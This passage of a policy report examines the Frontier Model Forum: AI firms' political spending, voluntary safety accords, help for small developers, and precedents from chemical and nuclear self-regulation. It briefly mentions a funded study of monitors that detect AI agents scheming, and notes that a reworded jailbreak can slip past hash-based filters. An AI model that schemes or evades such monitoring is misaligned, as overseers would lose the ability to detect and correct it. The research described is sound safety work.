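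In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed opposing sides of this disagreement. Leading the Future supported candidates who favoured a single, lighter set of national rules, and Public First supported those who wanted stricter oversight.

| Forum member | Political money linked to the company or its leaders |
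|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million from the company to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the Public First network; $1 million from its chief executive to the network |
| OpenAI | $25 million from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to Leading the Future |
| Meta | $65 million announced for two committees of its own, for state-level contests |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Donations to federal candidates of both parties through ordinary corporate committees |

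The figures for Meta and the description of the last three companies come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of these networks. Anthropic donated on the condition that nobody use its money to influence an election, though money for educating the public may free other donors' money for campaigning. OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, but Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

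The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in June. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, based on federal records, which is more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

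Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won seats in Congress, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't prove that it had more influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Its money also didn't always buy agreement. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

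The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the AI industry, including its executives and investors, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election. The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The total is about 60 times the Forum's 2025 income, so the Forum's restraint removes only a tiny part of the industry's political influence.

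An industry body that speaks only when every member agrees will rarely take a specific position. If each of six companies had an 80% chance of accepting a proposed policy, independently of the others, all six would accept it only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The actual chance could be higher, since the companies share some interests, but on state laws it is probably close to zero.

### Separate promises to governments

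Governments don't need an industry body to reach the largest developers. In August 2026, the White House invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to a briefing on a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had pointed out that a company that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

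Between September and December, Forum members signed four public documents on AI safety or security, in different combinations.

| Forum member | White House accord, September 29 | Paris call, November 9 | Encryption guidance, December 2 | Cryptography statement, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
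| Meta | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The White House accord

The accord that companies signed with President Trump is officially called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its other two signatories are xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four requirements. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

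The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and they agreed on several, CNA reported. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

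This order is awkward because the auditors may start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards they will be audited against. If each company also writes its own standards, a good report on one may mean something different from a good report on another. An industry body could help by publishing a common minimum, but only four of the six signatories are members of the Forum.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish companies that break their promises, because they made them publicly.

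The commission would first have to be willing to bring a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. Vague promises would also make a case hard to win. A company that promised to hire an auditor and didn't would clearly have broken its word, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls were "robust".

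### The Paris call

On November 9, 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations and research institutes also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

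The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but Britain and Japan are not listed as signatories either. Others can still sign the call.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to report publicly on their systems' abilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and improve early warnings about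 serious incidents.

Several of these tasks overlap with the Forum's. A common public repository would also help outsiders compare the Forum members' test results. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. A signatory that ignored the call would therefore mainly risk embarrassment, unless one of the governments turned its promises into law.

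### The statements on cryptography

In the months before December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread danger, but they urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is also designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

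Technology companies issued a joint statement of support the same day. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* names eight signatories, including every Forum member except Meta. The signatories had little reason to disagree, since they were endorsing advice the government had already given.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further on December 5 in a statement that no other company signed. They said they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported that they also promised to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half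 of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The reports on the statement mention no penalty or outside inspector. Anyone can check part of the promise by connecting to a company's public website and seeing what kind of encryption it uses, but outsiders can't see who inside the company has access to the findings.

The statement also shows that companies can jointly resist a government. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their reply that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They may be right, but an official will find it harder to refuse two leading developers that agree than one alone.

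### One voice or several

A shared body would simplify communication between governments and developers. If ten governments each deal separately with six developers, there are 60 relationships to maintain. If each government and developer deals with one body instead, there are only 16. This would help small countries most, since they have few specialists and developers may not respond to them.

Pooled expertise is probably worth more to officials than convenience. A single developer can tell them what its own model does, but they need a comparison to know whether other models do the same. In June, that was the main question about Claude Fable 5, and the government heard the answer largely from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. If specialists from several members had run the comparison and published their method, officials would have had better reason to believe the result.

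The same dispute shows why members should still be able to speak to the government individually when they have a shared body to speak for them. Amazon's chief executive could raise his concerns about Anthropic's model without Anthropic's permission. If members had to agree before any of them spoke to the government, the company with the dangerous model could block the warning.

As with norms of conduct, a joint position on policy would tend towards whatever the most reluctant member would accept. Anthropic's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models would be dropped early if another member objected. The body could reduce this problem by reporting disagreements as well as agreements. A legislator would learn much more from "Four members support a legal duty to report incidents and two oppose it" than from a vague sentence that all six could sign.

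Industry promises may also reduce the pressure for laws. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in response to the accord that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

The accord can hardly be the main reason that Congress has not acted, since members of Congress had failed to agree long before the companies signed. It may help supporters of legislation, because the companies accepted by signing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Cato Institute notes that the accord's combination of internal controls and independent audits resembles some of the proposals in Congress. The accord is more dangerous if officials treat a signature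 as proof of compliance. They could avoid this by setting a date on which they will ask for legislation if the companies have missed their deadlines.

The bills before Congress in December 2026 could change what an industry body does. If Congress passed something like the draft SAFE AI Act, agencies would need precise definitions and tests during the 18 months before most of its measures took effect. The Forum's comments would then help shape legal requirements for companies rather than agency advice. Members would have more reason to dispute the wording of those comments, and the Forum would find it harder to argue that its technical advice was not lobbying.

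## Supporting smaller developers and outside researchers

Safety tests and safeguards cost money, and most AI developers have far less of it than the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum helps outsiders mainly by publishing advice and paying for research. It has done little so far specifically for small developers, and some competitors accuse the leading American companies of using safety to shut them out.

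### Why large developers would help small ones

Large developers have a safety reason to help small ones, since attackers can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. An accident at a small firm could also damage the whole industry's reputation.

Some kinds of help cost little to give. For example, a test set that cost $1 million to develop costs almost nothing to copy, so its owner could give it to 50 other firms. Large developers will probably share their tests more readily than their best safeguards, because those safeguards can be a selling point.

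Frontier developers also have a political reason to help smaller firms. Smaller firms will fight a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow, and officials who worry about competition may side with them. Both have less reason to object if free tools let small firms comply cheaply.

The safety argument for helping other developers applies mostly to those near the frontier, because a start-up with a weak model poses little danger whatever its safeguards. The outsiders whose safeguards matter most, such as xAI and Moonshot, can pay for much of the work themselves. American companies would also find it politically awkward to help Moonshot.

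### What the Forum offers outsiders

An industry body can help a small developer in several ways, and the Forum provides some of them.

| Form of help | What a small developer would get | Does the Forum provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public guidance | Advice it would otherwise have to work out or buy | Yes, free to everyone |
| Shared test sets | A way to measure its model's dangerous abilities | In part, through research grants |
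| Safety tools | Software, such as filters, that it can run itself | Plans to share some that are too sensitive to publish |
| Grants | Money for safety work | Only for research projects |
| Mentoring | Experienced staff to help with its first tests and policies | None announced |
| Cheaper membership | A seat at a price it can afford | None announced |
| Warnings | News of jailbreaks and attackers | Planned a pilot in 2026 |

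Some of the guidance covers work that many small firms do. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents in June 2026 and one on testing models in several languages in July. Outsiders can also comment on the Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks, although the Forum will consult its members before deciding which comments to adopt.

A company with two security engineers may struggle to turn this advice into a working test. Mentoring would help, but it takes up skilled people's time. A specialist who mentored ten small firms for one day a month each would spend about half her working days on it.

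### The pilot for non-members

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum promised a pilot in which companies outside the Forum would voluntarily exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May the Forum said it was still working on this. By early December it had not publicly named a participant or reported a result. The pilot may be running quietly, since a company might not want its rivals' customers to know that it receives such warnings.

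Even if the pilot succeeds, it will begin with companies like xAI rather than start-ups. A start-up that adapts another firm's open-weight model would probably not qualify, even though further training can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

The Forum also has to decide what outsiders should give in return. If they receive every warning for free, members may ask why they pay fees. The Forum could ask outsiders for findings that members can't easily buy, instead of money. For example, a firm could report the jailbreaks it discovers and tell the sender of a warning whether it applied to the firm's own model.

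Antitrust risk is another obstacle, and Congress may reduce it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about biological threats, cyber threats and loss of control over AI systems. Such a law could help small firms take part without paying for much legal advice.

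### The AI Safety Fund

The $12 million AI Safety Fund is the Frontier Model Forum's main financial contribution to people outside its membership. The Forum's *Annual Report* describes two rounds of grants.

The first round, which opened in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biological safety tests and on ways to deal with dangerous capabilities and detect deceptive behaviour in AI. The second round, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000 each.

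The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees on December 11, 2025. Several work on biological risks. The California Institute of Technology is building a system to detect dangerous proteins, and the British company Faculty AI is automating attacks on models to find biosecurity risks. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is developing monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's behaviour, without access to the model's inner workings. The University of Toronto is studying whether AI agents that work in groups can regulate one another's behaviour through sanctions.

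The fund received more than 100 proposals and accepted fewer than one in nine. It had asked for proposals in late 2024, and applicants waited about a year for a decision. Developers had released several new models by then, so a test designed for the old ones may already have been too easy.

Part of the delay may be due to the Forum taking over the fund's management from the Meridian Institute in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's early notice, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, had stressed that the administrator was independent. The Forum, whose board consists of employees of six companies, now manages money for research that could embarrass those companies.

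The announcement calls the review of proposals rigorous but names no reviewers. The Forum could restore some independence by letting an outside panel choose the projects and publishing the panel members' names. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the grantee FAR.AI, co-wrote the August 2026 call for more openness about the Forum's information-sharing channel, which is at least one sign that grantees still feel free to criticise the Forum.

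The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves roughly $2.8 million before running costs. At the second round's average grant size, that would pay for about six more grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money is reserved for narrow research projects on urgent problems. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the fund began and are not on its list of funders, so they would be obvious companies to ask for more money.

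None of this money pays small developers to make their products safer. Faculty AI and another grantee, FutureHouse, build AI systems, but their grants are for research on risks. A small developer benefits only if it can use what the researchers produce.

A small firm can use some of the grant-funded work, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. But another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models help with bacterial weapons, and at the time of the annual report those prompts were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The tests a small firm most needs may therefore be the hardest to share. An industry body could instead run the tests on the firm's model and report the scores without showing the firm the questions.

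### A precedent from counter-terrorism

Social media companies have tried a similar kind of support. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, partly because terrorists who lost their accounts on one platform moved to another.

Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from images and videos that serve as digital fingerprints. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database. Other members calculate hashes for new uploads and look for matches. Each platform then decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching video. The database contains only hashes, so a small platform can recognise known propaganda without collecting it.

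By 2020 the database covered about 300,000 distinct images and videos, and by 2024 GIFCT had more than two dozen members. One early participant was JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that Islamic State supporters had used to spread propaganda. A Polish developer ran the site largely by himself and could not have built such a database alone.

GIFCT requires members to ban terrorist activity in their terms of service and publish regular transparency reports. A platform that doesn't yet meet the conditions can get mentoring from Tech Against Terrorism, a partner organisation that advises small companies on their policies. The Frontier Model Forum also has entry conditions, but it has not announced similar help for firms that don't meet them.

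Critics of GIFCT object that outsiders can't inspect the database. In 2020 a group of human rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch, warned that the database might lead platforms to delete evidence of war crimes, because a journalist's recording of an atrocity can look much like propaganda. If one company labels such a video wrongly, the mistake can spread to every platform that removes matches automatically. Small platforms are the most likely to remove matches this way, since they have few people to check them. At first the database also covered Islamist groups much better than far-right ones, and GIFCT widened its scope in 2021.

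An AI body could copy the mentoring more easily than the database. A copied video stays much the same, so its hash still matches, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak so that it may no longer match. A hash also reveals almost nothing about how to make a terrorist video, while a useful warning about a jailbreak has to explain how the jailbreak works. A small firm with poor security could leak something dangerous. The body might do better to give such firms filters that block known attacks than to send them the attacks.

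ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a project launched in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, works on free safety tools. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with it to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the user writes. A small company can download them and use them to screen what its own model receives and produces. The company still has to write a sensible policy and pay for computing power, and the filter doesn't show how dangerous the company's own model is.

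### Cohere's "cartel" charge

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12, 2026. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He objected to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies setting safety standards for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances, and called them "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he disagrees about who should write them and whose interests they should protect.

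His main example comes from finance. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating agencies a special official status, without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The commission recognised a few more over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back down to three. The agencies also took payment from the companies whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to securities based on risky mortgages.

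This comparison is a good warning for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would decide who is qualified to audit developers. If it published its criteria and accepted every auditor that met them, it would avoid one of the mistakes Gomez describes. The comparison applies much less well to the Frontier Model Forum, which has no official status and can't stop a competitor from selling a model.

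Some European companies have made similar complaints. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* quotes the French developer Mistral as saying that some incumbents were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". An executive at Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the leading developers' position "totally self-serving".

The leading labs have mostly answered the general accusation rather than Gomez himself. Two days after the post, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, defended the companies' joint work, saying it was better to cooperate on safety and that airlines had long done the same, NDTV Profit reported. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to critics that the company's proposals cover only the most advanced models, according to reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*, a Greek account of Sam Altman's interview with Politico. Amodei had argued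 in August that the company tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour their smaller competitors.

Gomez objected mainly to who writes the rules, which Anthropic's answer about who must follow them doesn't address. An exemption for small firms also ends once they become serious competitors, which is when a leading company would have the most reason to want them held back. But the supposed cartel is not very united. In the same interview, Altman contrasted OpenAI's approach with the view that a single laboratory in San Francisco should control the technology, which he called a completely unacceptable trade-off.

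Cohere has its own commercial interest in the dispute. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere has agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, valuing the combined company at about $20 billion. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers, where no foreign company or government can switch them off. When US export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline in June, Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments. Cohere therefore benefits from distrust of the American labs, though Gomez may still be right about them.

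Cohere CEO Gomez wants AI safety solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere has since acted in line with this by signing the Paris call in November, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. So Cohere will make joint safety commitments with the companies he criticised, at least when governments take part.

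### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Much of the dispute is over fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year: $2 million for tests, $1 million for filters and monitoring software, $1.5 million for an outside audit and $500,000 for staff. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the rule, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%, which could be its entire profit.

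In practice, a large developer pays more because it has more models to test. But even if it paid ten times as much as the small firm, the $50 million would be only 0.5% of its revenue, a twentieth of the proportion the small firm pays.

The design of the rule can change the small firm's bill a great deal.

| Design | Small firm's yearly cost | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for everything | $5 million | 10% |
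| Shared tests and free software | $2 million | 4% |
| The same, plus an audit paid from a common fund | $500,000 | 1% |
| A lower tier that requires only one shared test and a short report | $100,000 | 0.2% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that large developers could afford to help. If six of them split the cost of auditing 20 such firms, each would pay $5 million a year, or another 0.05% of its revenue.

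An audit can cost far more at the frontier. According to figures in The American Conservative, Anthropic's evaluation contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, four times the small firm's entire revenue. A rule requiring every developer to buy the same service would put most of them out of business.

Tiered rules are meant to prevent this. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Only very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. A company would be in this top tier if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous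 three years.

Revenue and spending are easy to check but are an imperfect guide to danger. A developer that had spent $12 billion but earned only $4 billion would fall outside the top tier, however capable its model was. Tiers based on capability, as in Demis Hassabis's proposal, match the danger more closely. But a small firm whose model crosses the threshold faces the full cost at once, perhaps before the model has earned anything. Free tests and tools would help most at that point.

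Waiting for an assessment can hurt a small firm as much as paying for one. The newsletter warns that a shortage of approved assessors could amount to a ban. If an assessment took nine months to arrange, a start-up with enough money for a year would have three months left to find customers. The bill would require a government watchdog to check each year whether there are enough assessors and whether new ones can enter the market.

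Seats on the body that writes the rules let small firms point out an expensive requirement before it becomes final, though they don't directly lower the cost of complying. A company of 30 people can't easily send an engineer to a meeting every week, so several small firms might elect one representative, and the body could pay for that person's time.

Membership fees could depend on revenue too. An equal share of the Forum's 2025 income would be $500,000 per member, or 1% of the small firm's revenue. A fee of 0.005% of revenue would still bring in $500,000 from the large developer in the example, and $2,500 from the small one.

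## Judging whether a body works

An industry body can hold meetings and publish reports for years without making its members' products any safer. To judge it, outsiders need to know what members did differently because of it and how much harm that prevented. They can't yet find this out for the Frontier Model Forum. But researchers have studied an older chemical industry programme in enough detail to show how to measure a body's effect and how easily a simple comparison misleads.

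### Activity, conduct and results

Suppose a body warns its members about a jailbreak. Sending the warning is an activity. If a member then adds a filter that blocks the jailbreak, the body may have changed that member's conduct. The result that matters to the public is fewer attackers getting dangerous help.

| Level | Typical claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "We sent members 40 warnings" | A count, which the body can make itself |
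| Conduct | "Members fixed the flaws" | Dated records of each member's safeguards, and of what it had already planned to do |
| Results | "Fewer people came to harm" | Incident counts under a fixed definition, and a comparison with similar firms outside the body |

Activity is the easiest of these to count, so most annual reports describe it. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists briefs, meetings and grants, but no safeguards that members changed as a result.

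Anyone judging whether the body changed its members' conduct has to consider what they would have done anyway. A member that adds a filter a month after receiving a warning may have planned the filter before the warning arrived. The body could settle many such cases by asking each recipient, on the day a warning arrives, whether it already knew about the flaw and was working on a fix.

Results are hardest to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose the industry has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year and a good body would cut this to 5%. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 60% with the good body (0.95¹⁰) and about 35% with a useless one (0.9¹⁰), so a decade without an accident would be weak evidence of success. Near misses are more common and therefore more informative, but the number recorded also depends on how willing companies are to report them, so it may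 rise when a body persuades its members to be more honest.

### Who joins, and why it matters

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary body, so members and outsiders may differ before the body does anything. Researchers call this selection bias. If careful developers have two incidents a year each, careless ones have six, and only the careful ones join, members will average a third as many incidents as outsiders even if the body has no effect.

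The bias can also run the other way. A firm with a poor record may join because it has the most to learn, or because membership protects it from criticism. The members of a useful body could then look worse than outsiders.

Comparing changes instead of levels removes part of the problem. If members go from ten incidents a year to six while outsiders go from twelve to eight, both improved by four, probably because of something that affected everyone, such as better software. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the body. It also needs enough firms in both groups, which is a serious difficulty for a body with six members.

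### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied precedent. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

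The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

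King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and treated it as dirty if it emitted more than that.

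Large, well-known companies were more likely to join than others, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

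The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. That does not by itself show that the association's programme, Responsible Care, worked, because members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that would make it look worse in a comparison of members with non-members.

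King and Lenox also describe how a weak programme can do harm by acting as a "smoke screen". If every company can display the same badge, customers and campaigners find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

Two later studies dealt with selection more directly. One of them, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled about four years of that decline.

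Their method uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on the outcome. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow gives up less by joining Responsible Care, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Joining also brings in Dow's Louisiana plant, which the New Jersey regulators gave Dow no direct reason to change. A change in Louisiana is therefore more likely to come from the programme. The reasoning fails if Dow responds to the New Jersey regulators by installing the same new equipment at both plants.

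The draft also shows that raw figures can mislead. During the 1990s, members reduced their air pollution per employee by 11.8% a year and non-members by 2.6%, but members had no advantage after adjustment for differences between the plants and for selection. Membership made pollution worse in only a few of the draft's tests, by 7–9%, so the published 15.9% probably depends a good deal on the choice of sample and method. No version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

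The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about workplace safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

Here too the raw figures show the opposite. According to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12. The estimate implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate at other companies. Members were larger and dirtier, so they may well have been more dangerous, but that is a large difference to infer from a statistical model. The result is also significant only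 at the 10% level, which is weaker than researchers usually require, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all.

A second method, which pairs each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is a fall of about 29% from the rate members would have had without the programme, estimated by adding 0.66 to their actual rate. This smaller figure is a safer guide to the programme's effect, although matching can't account for differences that the researchers didn't observe.

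Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by what each improvement costs a company and what it gains. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and liability costs, and managers can achieve a lot by focusing on safety, since workers want to stay safe. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and because the law didn't regulate several of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing by emitting less. Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. This pressure may have been enough to get them to prevent accidents, which already saved money, but not to reduce pollution at a net cost.

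An AI industry body that gets its members to block jailbreaks, which protects their reputations, may still fail to get them to delay releasing a profitable model.

### What certification added

The chemical association eventually responded to its critics. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 Responsible Care facilities to ask nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor.

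*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that third-party certification made no measurable difference to emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

| Study | Sample | Effect on members |
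|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Slower improvement in emissions; not significant when each company is compared with itself |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 fewer with matching |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect of certification on emissions |
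| Li and colleagues (2018) | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant effect of certification on accidents |

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices. A company can have a well-documented procedure for reducing waste and still produce as much waste as before. Likewise, confirming that an AI developer has a safety process does not show that its models are hard to misuse. The accident result may have another explanation. The 2014 draft found no significant benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, and suggests that only the programme's early years helped, or that other companies had caught up.

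### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends its own inspectors, and its ratings affect what members pay for insurance.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.

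INPO then gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40% of sites received a 1 and 10–15% a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s.

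The grades affected utilities' finances as well as their pride. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried to do without INPO. A utility could resign from INPO, but doing so would have put its insurance at risk.

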